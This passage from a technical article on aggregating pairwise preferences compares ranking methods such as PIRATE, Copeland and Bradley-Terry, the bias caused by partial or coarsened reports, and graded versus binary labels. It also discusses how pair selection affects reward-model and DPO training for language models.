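2. Calculate a margin of error, $b_{ij}=\sqrt{\ln(3Tn/\delta)/N_{ij}}$, where T is the number of judges, n the number of options, $N_{ij}$ the number of comparisons of i and j, and δ the acceptable risk of a wrong answer.
3. Draw an arrow from i to j if i's share minus the margin exceeds j's share plus the margin.
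4. Follow the arrows. If one leads from A to B and another from B to C, conclude that A is better than C, even if nobody compared them.
5. To find the best k options in order, stop once the best is known to beat n − 1 others, the next n − 2, and so on for k options. Otherwise ask for more judges.

With three options and δ = 5%, the 1,140 first-and-second reports are enough for only one arrow, from A to B. The difference in shares between A and B is 0.43, which exceeds twice the margin of error, 0.23. Between A and C, the difference is 0.52, just below the required 0.53. If the proportions stayed the same, PIRATE would need about 1,180 judges to name A as the best and about 167,000 to rank all three.

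The number of judges needed depends on the identification rate (share of reports times squared margin). To rank all the options, PIRATE must determine the order of every pair of neighbours in the true ranking, so the pair with the lowest rate determines how many judges it needs. To find only the best k, it must order the neighbouring pairs among those k and find a path of arrows from the lowest-ranked of them to every weaker option, which can be much easier. In the example, the limiting rate is 0.0415 for finding the winner, about 100 times the rate of 0.0004 for the full order.

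If c is the limiting rate, the expected number of judges is at most

$$\frac{128}{c}\,\ln\frac{96\,n}{c\,\delta}.$$

Migali and colleagues also prove that for small enough c and δ below 1/2, every method with the same guarantee needs at least $\frac{1}{16c}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}$ judges on some problem with that rate. They call PIRATE near-optimal because both bounds grow in proportion to 1/c, apart from logarithms. But the constants are far apart. For the full order in the example, the upper bound is about 5 million judges and the lower bound is about 240, so the upper bound is of little use for planning a study.

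Although PIRATE is a general method, it loses little efficiency in the special cases that earlier researchers studied. Suppose the rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model with strengths between 1/2 and 1. If each judge names only a favourite out of n options, PIRATE needs about n times as many judges as it would with full rankings. If each judge reports the top h in order, it needs about n/h times as many. No method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

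The simulations used a simpler version of PIRATE, without the margin of error or the stopping rule, so every observed majority produced an arrow. If judges have compared every pair and the majorities contain no cycle, following the arrows adds nothing to counting the options that each one beats directly, which is Copeland's method. Migali and colleagues did not test Copeland, so their result is evidence for using majorities but does not show that PIRATE is better than Copeland. PIRATE has an advantage when some pairs never appear. If A beats B and B beats C, but judges never compare A with C, Copeland ties A and B with one point each. PIRATE follows the arrows from A through B to C and ranks them in that order.

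On real data the differences were smaller. For the 25 most-rated films in the MovieLens dataset, PIRATE approached the reference order about as fast as the other methods. PIRATE did slightly better than they did on the sushi rankings, with only the top and bottom three places revealed. Migali and colleagues attribute the small gap to the shortage of data. The film test is also weak evidence because the reference order came from average ratings, and people choose which films to rate.

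### Which method to use

If judges have compared every pair many times, Copeland's method is the safest way to recover the order, because it works under every rank-dependent rule that keeps the majorities right. PIRATE is better if some pairs are missing or if the analyst wants to know when there is enough data. Feedback arc set is worth trying when the majorities contain a cycle and there are few options. For example, suppose A beats B by ten reports, B beats C by ten, and C beats A by two. Copeland's method gives each option one point, so all three tie, while feedback arc set goes against the two-report majority and returns the order A, B, C.

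Bradley-Terry is the better choice when many pairs have only a few comparisons and there is reason to trust its margins, ideally because someone fixed the pairs in advance. A rank-dependent rule that meets the nesting condition also guarantees the right order with enough comparisons, though it may need many if the rankings don't follow a Plackett-Luce model. If the analyst doesn't know how the pairs were chosen, they can run both Copeland and Bradley-Terry and examine the pairs on which the two disagree. In the invented example, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 73% of the time, but A won only 52% of their 100 comparisons. A mismatch that large is a good reason to trust the majorities instead.

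Ranking options by overall win rate is suitable only if every option faced the same mix of opponents. Ranking them by win rate against a single benchmark is risky whenever the choice of pairs may have depended on the judges' rankings.

Copeland's main limitation is that it needs repeated comparisons of each pair. If the smallest margin is m and the analyst accepts a total risk ε of any wrong majority among K options, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of comparisons per pair:

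$$\frac{2}{m^2}\,\ln\frac{K(K-1)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With 15 options, a smallest margin of 0.1 (55% to 45%) and a 5% risk, this is about 1,530 comparisons for each of the 105 pairs, or 161,000 in total. With 150 options, the number per pair rises only to about 2,460, but there are 11,175 pairs. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (2020) finds the same logarithmic growth for a version of the Mallows model in which each judge ranks only some of the options. Asking judges to rank longer lists can reduce the number of judges, but not the number of comparisons needed per pair.

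When a pair has only one comparison, its "majority" is a single vote, so Copeland cannot average out the noise. Bradley-Terry can still combine evidence across pairs if its assumptions hold. If the evidence is too weak to order two options, leaving them tied may be better. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) presents a method for producing partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons, which separates options only when the data justify it.

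## Correcting for the coarsening, or collecting comparisons that avoid it

A good ranking method can recover the order, but not the strengths, from distorted win rates. To recover the strengths, the analyst has to model the coarsening or collect comparisons that avoid it.

### Estimating the strengths and the coarsening together

The usual Bradley-Terry fit assumes that the report "i over j" means only that the judge ranks i above j. It therefore maximises the *face-value likelihood*, which is the product of $\theta_i/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$ over all such reports.

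The *marginal likelihood* is the probability of receiving those reports, which also depends on how judges choose what to reveal. If $w_{ij}$ judges report "i over j", it is

$$L_M(\theta,\lambda)=\prod_{i\neq j}q_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability of that report from the earlier sections, a sum over all the rankings that put i above j. The analyst looks for the strengths and the λ that together make the product largest. If all the λ are known to be equal, the two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor and give the same strengths.

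A 2018 simulation compared the face-value and marginal fits on Plackett-Luce rankings of four options with strengths 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, averaging over 100 runs. When each pair of places was equally likely to appear, the face-value fit estimated the strengths very accurately. The marginal fit was almost as accurate, although it had five more unknowns.

When judges always reported their top two, the strengths estimated by taking those reports at face value were biased, as the formula for top-two reports predicts, and the marginal likelihood did better. The face-value order was still decent and kept improving as the sample grew.

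In the third setting, λ(r,s) was proportional to 8 − r − s, so first and second place appeared together five times as often as third and fourth. The face-value strengths were again biased, but much less. The observed odds of the strongest option against the weakest were 3.45, compared with 1.5 in the top-two setting and true odds of 4.

The marginal likelihood becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Each $q_{ij}$ is a sum over K!/2 rankings, or 12 rankings for four options, 1.8 million for ten and about 650 billion for fifteen. Faster algorithms can shorten the sum, but the analyst still has to estimate more λ values as options are added (105 for fifteen), and the reports contain little information about these values when the strengths are nearly equal.

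An analyst who knows the reporting rule does not have to estimate λ. If judges always report their top two, the analyst can read "i over j" as "i first, j second" and fit the model using the probability of that event. Each ranking is then consistent with exactly one possible report, so the two likelihoods coincide and the bias disappears.

If only the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths $b_i$ are available, the analyst can invert the bias formula. Those strengths are proportional to $1/(S-\theta_i)$, where S is the total strength, so

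$$\frac{\theta_i}{S}=1-(K-1)\,\frac{1/b_i}{\sum_j 1/b_j}.$$

In the example with answers A, B and C, the formula turns the fitted strengths of 3.17, 1.27 and 1 into 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which are again in the ratio 14 to 5 to 1. This shortcut is fragile when there are many options, because the fitted strengths are then almost equal, so the formula magnifies small sampling errors and can even give a weak option a negative strength.

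### Weighting the comparisons that appear

*Inverse-probability weighting* is a common correction for missing data. A comparison that had a 5% chance of being recorded counts 20 times, to make up for the 19 similar ones that were lost.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, use it for shoppers, who can only compare items they have considered. They assume that item i comes to a customer's attention with probability $\pi_i$, and that the probability for a pair is the product $\pi_i\pi_j$. A logistic model estimates $\pi_i$ from the item's features. Leaving out the parts of their model that let tastes vary between customers, the quantity to maximise is

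$$\sum_{\text{reports "}i\text{ over }j\text{"}}\frac{1}{\pi_i\pi_j}\,\log\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j},$$

minus a penalty on large parameters.

The weight is the same whichever item wins, so, like the pair weights that Zhao and Xia studied, it cannot correct for rank-dependent coarsening. It can help when the model is too simple to fit every pair, because it keeps the most visible items from dominating the fit.

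Correcting for the coarsening would require weighting each comparison by an amount that depends on the winner. In the earlier example, top-two reports include one in eight of the preferences for A over C but 55% of those for C over A, so weights of 8 and 1.81 would restore the true odds of 14 to 1. Calculating these weights requires either the strengths the analyst is trying to estimate or a separate sample of full rankings.

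Chen and colleagues tested their model on 311,089 transactions from a Taiwanese wine retailer, predicting which categories of wine customers would buy for the first time. The model's list of ten recommendations included 9.1% of those categories on average, compared with 7.6% for a list of the most popular categories. With a single recommendation, the two methods performed almost equally well. The main comparison doesn't include the model without the weights, so the improvement could come entirely from personalisation.

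The wine data also fit the assumptions poorly. A customer provides a comparison between two wines only by buying exactly one of them, and that wine counts as preferred even if the customer never saw the other. The probability of buying exactly one is not a product of one factor per wine. Suppose customers buy categories independently, some with probability 10% and others with probability 1%. Two of the popular categories form a pair for 18% of customers, and two of the rare ones for 2%. A product rule that matches both figures predicts 6% for a popular category with a rare one, but the correct figure is 10.8%.

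### Several comparisons from one ranking

When a judge supplies several comparisons, multiplying their Bradley-Terry probabilities treats them as independent. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and a judge reports "A over B" and "A over C". Each has probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4. But both are true exactly when A comes first, which has probability 1/3.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, handle this by adding up the probabilities of all full rankings that agree with every reported comparison. They train language models on tasks with several automatic checks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. One program counts as better than another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second only test 3, and the third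 only test 1, then the first beats the third and the second is comparable with neither. Three rankings agree with this, one for each place the second program could take. Their probabilities add up to $\theta_1/(\theta_1+\theta_3)$, which doesn't depend on the second program.

A recurrence avoids listing the rankings. Let H(R) be the probability that the options in a set R fill the remaining places without contradicting a reported comparison. An option can come next if R contains nothing that the judge reported as better. With θ(R) for the total strength of R,

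$$H(R)=\sum_{i\text{ can come next}}\frac{\theta_i}{\theta(R)}\,H(R\setminus\{i\}),\qquad H(\varnothing)=1.$$

For "A over B" and "A over C", A must come first and B and C can follow in either order, so the answer is $\theta_A/S$. The number of sets can still double with each extra option. Eight responses give at most 256 sets, and the calculation added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments. With 30 options, there could be more than a billion sets.

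Yamashita and colleagues also trained models on the same comparisons treated as separate DPO pairs. On short Python problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model passed all tests 44.7% of the time when trained with the joint likelihood and 39.7% with separate pairs. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9% and 66.3%. On one instruction-following benchmark, the figures were 61.3% and 61.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

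The joint likelihood also gives the right strengths in the earlier example, where each judge compares A with B and then the winner with C. But it is still a face-value likelihood, so it does not correct for reports that depend on the ranking in other ways. For example, if a judge reveals only the top three of ten options, summing over every possible place for the other seven ignores that they all ranked below the top three.

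Treating comparisons from the same ranking as independent makes the estimated strengths look too certain, even when they are unbiased, as they are when all pairs from a full ranking are used. With nine equally strong responses, the number of rivals that A beats in one ranking has a variance of 6.67, compared with 2 for eight independent comparisons. For estimating A's overall win rate, the eight comparisons from one ranking provide only as much information as about 2.4 independent ones. An analyst can account for this dependence in the error bars by resampling whole judges instead of single comparisons.

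*Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (Pan, Tsang and colleagues, 2019) uses "coarsened" to mean that the ranking model is only roughly right, for example because some users are less reliable than others. Its method, CoarsenRank, assumes that the observed data lie close to ideal data that the model would fit, and fits the model to the whole neighbourhood of the observed data. This gave consistent improvements on four real datasets. CoarsenRank is not designed to correct for what judges left out, and top-two reports can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly while giving the wrong strengths.

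### Four ways to spend a labelling budget

Collecting better comparisons is often easier than correcting bad ones. Suppose a team wants to rank four options and can pay for 3,000 reports. The table compares four designs under the Plackett-Luce model. The first four columns of figures are for closely matched options A, B, C and D, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last column is for widely spaced options, with strengths 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The report counts show how many reports are needed to reduce the risk of a wrong majority to 1% for each pair of neighbours in the true order, using the same bound as before.

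| What the judge reports | Odds of A against D (true value 4) | Margin of A over B (true value 0.14) | Share of the rarest pair | Reports needed, close options | Reports needed, spaced options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pair drawn at random in advance | 4 | 0.14 | 17% | 2,710 | 83 |
| First and second | 1.5 | 0.08 | 5% | 56,400 | 34 billion |
| First and last | 11.3 | 0.31 | 9% | 1,030 | 6,000 |
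| First and a random other | 4 | 0.14 | 10% | 1,930 | 4,170 |

Comparing the best option with the worst is the fastest design when the options are close, because it more than doubles the margin between A and B. When the options are far apart, almost every judge puts A first and D last, so only 0.15% of reports compare A with B and the advantage disappears. Comparing the best option with a random other one keeps the estimated strengths unbiased, but it has a similar weakness at the bottom of the ranking, since C and D are compared only when one of them comes first.

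Top-two reports do badly in both cases because they leave small margins everywhere and rarely compare the weakest options. The figure of 34 billion assumes that the analyst relies on majorities alone. Counting how often each option comes first would reveal the order far sooner, but only if the analyst knows the reporting rule.

Only random pairs recover the order within 3,000 reports in both cases. They also take less work per report, because the judge reads two options instead of four. With 6,000 readings, judges can produce 3,000 reports on random pairs or 1,500 of any other kind, though 1,500 are still enough for best against worst to recover the order of the close options. Random pairs also preserve the majority when groups of judges disagree about the order.

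If judges will read all four options anyway, the team should consider asking them to rank all four. Each judge then provides a comparison for every pair, with no bias in the odds. About 450 judges would be enough for the close options and 14 for the spaced ones. Ranking four options takes longer than naming the best and the worst, but for the close options it would still save judging time overall unless it took more than twice as long.

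### Asking how much better

Developers can also lose information within a single comparison, for example by letting judges answer "much better" or "slightly better" and then keeping only the direction. The Llama 3 developers collected four levels of preference. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), they merged the top two levels for training and discarded the other two. Discarding those levels also removes the closest comparisons, much as dropping ties does.

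*When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that graded answers can give a worse ranking than binary ones. The result concerns a counting method that adds up the answers for each pair, for example with +2 for "much better", +1 for "better", and −1 and −2 for the same answers in the other direction. Reducing every answer to +1 or −1 makes the probability of a wrong order fall faster as comparisons accumulate. With enough comparisons, the binary version makes only a negligible fraction of the graded version's errors. This holds for two items and for longer rankings.

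The proof depends on the model of how people choose a grade. In that model, the probability that i beats j by k levels is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j\text{ by }k)=P(i\text{ beats }j)\cdot m(k),$$

where m(k) is the same for every pair. The direction depends on how far apart the items are, but the size of the grade doesn't. Judges would say "much better" as often about two nearly equal answers as about a brilliant answer and a terrible one. The grades are then pure noise, and discarding them helps. With five levels and the least favourable m(k), a graded answer about a nearly even pair is worth only 0.56 of a binary one.

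Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback. In all three, large differences are rarer than small ones. But this pattern comes from pooling many pairs, so it does not show that the size of a difference is unrelated to the gap between the items.

Under a different assumption, graded answers are worth more than binary ones. Suppose each judge perceives the true quality gap plus normally distributed noise, and says "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds one standard deviation of the noise. For a nearly even pair, 32% of answers are then "much better". Adding up the grades makes each answer worth about 1.32 binary ones, because a strong preference now contains evidence about the gap. If the same 32% of answers were "much better" under Xu and colleagues' model, a graded answer would be worth 0.89 binary ones.

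Their simulations all favour binary answers, but the simulated data come from their own model. They also used film ratings from MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they summed either the rating differences or just the signs of those differences in 70% of the data, then predicted which film the remaining users would rate higher. The signs predicted significantly better. This is real evidence, but the test suits the binary method because it checks only the direction of each held-out comparison, and the majority preference is a natural guide to that. If most viewers slightly prefer one film and a minority strongly prefers the other, the summed rating differences can favour the minority's film, and that prediction will usually be wrong for the held-out users.

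Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for reward models. They turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and minimise

$$-Z\log\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}-(1-Z)\log\frac{\theta_j}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

Their main assumption is that the average Z for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers i to j. They prove that the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the error on new data.

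"Binary" has a different meaning in this proof. For Xu and colleagues, a binary label is the direction of the judge's graded answer. Liu and colleagues compare the graded label with a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability equal to the share of people who prefer i. If that share is 75%, the coin flip has a variance of 0.1875, while a label on their five-level scale (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), drawn as in their experiment, has a variance of 0.0125. One graded label would therefore be as precise as the average of 15 votes, which is a lot to expect from one person who doesn't know how everyone else would vote.

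The experiment doesn't test whether people can do this. The researchers drew all the labels from population probabilities supplied by a reward model with 27 billion parameters, so the main assumption held by construction. They trained two small models, each five times per type of label, and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
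|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a middle category. On held-out data from the training distribution, the differences between binary and five-level labels were under half a percentage point. A second experiment fixed the number of examples and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend between 0% and 75% ties, and training on ties alone failed.

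Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This might help, but the labels will be biased if annotators don't follow that definition. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, and everyone cautiously says "slightly better" about whichever response they prefer. The average label is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, so the estimated odds in favor of A are 2.3 instead of 9. The estimated order is still right, as it often is under coarsening, but the estimate understates the strength of the preference.

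The order can also change when people who prefer one item use stronger words than people who prefer the other. If 60% of people find A slightly better and 40% find B much better, the average label for A is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45. This is below 0.5, so the graded labels put B ahead even though the binary ones favor A. Binary labels suit an analyst who wants the majority's choice here, but graded ones may be better for giving strong preferences more influence, if "much better" means roughly the same thing to different people.

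The two proofs are compatible because they start from different assumptions. The disagreement is about whether the size of one person's grade helps predict what other people would choose, which neither paper settles for human judgements of AI responses. A direct test would train one reward model on people's grades and another on only the direction of each grade, then compare how well they predict new votes.

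Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to collect the grades and keep the raw answers, since an analyst can reduce them to binary answers later but can't recover grades from binary answers. The analyst can then check whether "much better" is more common for pairs with lopsided votes. If so, the grades contain information worth using. If it is equally common for all pairs, Xu and colleagues' model is plausible and the directions are enough.

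## Training a reward model on sparse preferences

Ranking methods work on a fixed list of options that judges compare many times. A reward model has to score responses that no judge has seen. It is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Developers usually train it by minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

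where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood again, with r as the logarithm of strength.

In a typical dataset, each prompt has its own responses and each pair of responses is compared only once. If 74% of judges prefer one response to the other, that single vote has a 26% chance of being wrong, and no later vote corrects it. The reward model can average out such errors only by finding features that preferred responses share across prompts.

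Several guarantees for ranking fixed lists do not carry over to reward models trained on sparse preferences. Copeland's method, feedback arc set and PIRATE need repeated comparisons of each pair, which sparse data lacks. The proof that Bradley-Terry recovers the order under the nesting condition swaps two estimated strengths and keeps the others fixed. A network generally can't do this, because changing its parameters to move one score moves many others. The result about the odds does carry over. For each prompt, if the judges' rankings have strict complete consensus, the better response still has the better odds after rank-dependent coarsening. But a single vote is not enough to determine those odds, and the network may not reproduce them.

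### What the usual loss recovers

Pukdee and colleagues work out what training recovers without assuming that the comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model. For a given prompt x, let $q_{yy'}$ be the share of records in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. The *conditional preference distribution* is

$$\omega=\frac{q_{yy'}}{q_{yy'}+q_{y'y}}.$$

ω is the probability that y wins, given that the record compares y with y′. The observed odds for that prompt are ω/(1 − ω).

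A Bradley-Terry model can represent these odds exactly if and only if, for each prompt, some positive function h of the response satisfies

$$\frac{q_{yy'}}{q_{y'y}}=\frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that appears in the data. The reward is then log h. First-and-second reports from a Plackett-Luce model meet the condition with $h=1/(S-\theta)$, so an exact representation can still have the wrong strengths.

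One way to guarantee the condition is to draw the chosen response from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one from a distribution $p_-$, independently of each other once the prompt is given. Substituting the product of the two into the ratio gives

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

Conversely, any odds that fit a Bradley-Terry model could have come from independent draws of this kind, even if the actual data were not drawn that way. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit badly when a developer makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then far from independent.

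Some Olmo 3 pairs label a large model's response as better than a small model's without using a judge. The formula also gives the reward that a reward model would learn from these pairs. If the two responses are independent, the reward is the log of the ratio of the large model's probability of producing the text to the small model's. Before any filtering, the pairs fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, even though the labels don't record anyone's preferences.

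When no scores fit all the odds, training settles on a compromise. Let w be the share of records that compare y with y′ for prompt x, and let Δ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Adding the records in both directions, the pair contributes

$$w\bigl[-\omega\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\omega)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\bigr]$$

to the loss. The expression in brackets equals a quantity that depends only on ω plus the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the observed probability ω and the predicted probability σ(Δ). This divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The whole loss is therefore

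$$\text{constant}+\sum_{x,\{y,y'\}} w(x,\{y,y'\})\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\omega\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

Training searches for the closest available Bradley-Terry model, weighting each pair in proportion to how often it is compared. With unlimited data, these weights don't matter if some available reward function matches every ω. Otherwise, the fit matches common pairs more closely by allowing larger errors on rare ones.

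Pukdee and colleagues checked this by altering a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the same target, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original probabilities and 0.07 for the altered ones. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original set and 6.6 for the altered set.

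### How quickly a reward model learns the order

The number of comparisons the network needs depends partly on the margin, the difference between the target scores of two responses. The network orders a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself.

The other is *connectivity*, which measures how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that matter in the test. For two possible reward functions f and g, it compares how much they disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the test responses, and takes the worst case:

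$$\kappa=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

If two reward functions agree on every training pair but rank the test responses differently, κ is zero and the data cannot rule out the wrong one. For any threshold k, the accuracy on test pairs is, with high probability, at least

$$P(\text{margin}\ge k)-\frac{D\,c_n}{k^2\,\kappa},$$

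where D is a constant and $c_n$ depends on the complexity of the network and shrinks as the data grow.

In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order. This widened the narrowest margins and raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but the benefit shrank as the data grew. They then varied the quality of the rejected responses. Drawing almost only very bad or very good ones reduced connectivity, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. But high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when margins were already wide.

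They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback and were relabelled by another reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
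| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its narrower margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. But the comparison covers only four datasets, which also differ in many other ways. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while the test covers general instructions, so part of the apparent effect of connectivity comes from this mismatch in subject.

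### How a pair rule changes the target and the weights

A rule that selects pairs by position can change ω, and with it the rewards that a perfect fit would find. It also changes the weights w. The example with strengths of 14, 5 and 1 for A, B and C shows both effects. If the three pairs make up shares a, b and c of the reports, and each answer has its own free score, connectivity relative to an even draw is

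$$1-\sqrt{a^2+b^2+c^2-ab-bc-ca}.$$

| Places revealed | Target odds, A against C | Relative connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any two, evenly at random | 14 | 1 |
| First and second | 3.17 | 0.27 |
| Second and third | 14 | 0.42 |
| First and last | 44.3 | 0.59 |
| First and a random other | 14 | 0.71 |

Pairing the first-place item with a randomly chosen other item changes only the weights, while pairing it with the second-place or last-place item also changes the target. When each item's score can vary freely, all five rules still give the order A, B, C.

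A less flexible reward model can get the order wrong. Suppose A, B and C have 200, 300 and 100 words, and the reward is a single number v times the length. The fitted v is positive if the sum over pairs of (the longer answer's wins − its losses) × (the difference in length) is positive. With 380 comparisons of each pair at the true odds, and lengths in hundreds of words, the sum is −180 + 329 + 507 = 656. So v is positive, and the model ranks the answers by length as B, A, C, with A and B in the wrong order.

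With 1,140 first-and-second reports, the sum is −399 + 91 + 8 = −300, so the model scores shorter answers higher and ranks C, the worst answer, first. The weights alone can cause this, since combining the true odds with the first-and-second weights still gives a negative sum (−244). In both datasets, the majority prefers the better answer in every observed pair. Real networks are far more flexible than this model, but they also rely on features that many responses share.

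### Choosing a pair from N candidates

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse rules that pair the best of N language model responses with either the worst or another chosen at random. They assume every label follows one hidden reward, without noise or disagreement.

The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same language model, independent of the N candidates. Write F(y) for the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. A response is the best of N only if all the other candidates are worse, so when individual responses are rare,

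$$r(y)\approx(N-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}.$$

The order is right, but the size of the gaps depends on N, the number of candidates. If one response beats 90% of what the model writes and another beats 50%, the target odds between them are $1.8^{N-1}$, which is 1.8 for two candidates, 5.8 for four and about 6,700 for sixteen. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the target gains another term, $-(N-1)\log(1-F(y))$, and the gaps grow even faster.

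In practice, both responses come from the same set of candidates, so the chosen one is always better and every ω is 0 or 1. The loss keeps falling as the network widens the gap between their scores, and the final scores depend on whatever limits the network or its training. For a bounded, convex class of reward functions, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitted gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows. Their bound on the difference shrinks like 1/(N − 1) for best against random and exponentially for best against worst.

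This is consistent with the earlier result that pairing first place with a random other item leaves the strengths intact. That result assumes that judges follow a Plackett-Luce model and sometimes disagree, so the true odds are finite. When one deterministic scorer supplies all the labels, the true odds are infinite for every pair, so the order can be recovered but there are no finite strengths to recover.

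Increasing the number of candidates, N, widens the margins but narrows the range of comparisons. When N is large, the best-against-worst rule compares little except the very best responses with the very worst. The rule that pairs the best response with a fresh draw still compares the top response with all the others, so its comparisons remain connected. The upper bound on its connectivity includes a term that doesn't shrink with N, so the case against a large N is weaker for this rule.

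In synthetic tests with an independent rejected response, larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

The researchers also trained reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from Llama 3.1 8B and labels from a stronger reward model. As the number of pairs grew, small N caught up with large N but never overtook it. Training on 2,048 best-against-random pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 at N = 2, with a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. Best-against-worst pairs did better than best-against-random pairs when there were few of them and about equally well when there were many. The broad pattern was the same with responses from three other language models.

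These experiments measure how quickly a network learns the order given by another reward model. They don't test for bias in the strength of human preferences, because no human preferences are involved.

Developers can also change which candidates the language model produces. The margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates that fall between them, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend placing more candidates between the responses that matter most. As they predicted for telling harmful responses from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring candidates raised accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On grade-school maths problems, removing middling candidates helped. This fits the theory only because the language model was strong enough that its middling answers scored about as high as the correct answers in the test.

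### Training language models on the selected pairs

Most experiments on pair selection skip the reward model and train a language model directly with DPO. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the language model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and β controls how far training can move away from it. The ratio is the same one that determines the reward when chosen and rejected responses are independent.

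The researchers tested how much each side of the pair matters. They used a reward model to sort responses to each prompt into five quality levels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different combinations of those levels. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The win rate before training was 12.7%.

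| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen response moved the win rate by up to 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the rejected response. In another test, improving the chosen responses while keeping a similar quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

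Much of the gain may come from imitating good responses. Training on only the chosen UltraFeedback responses gave 35.8%, while a version of DPO that sampled its rejected responses from the model during training gave 37.6%. Pan and colleagues explain the similar results by showing that this version of DPO nearly reduces to imitation when β is small.

Training on the most extreme pairs possible can produce a worse model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) paired the best and worst responses according to a reward model and varied the number of candidates. The length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 45.2% with five candidates to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

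| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
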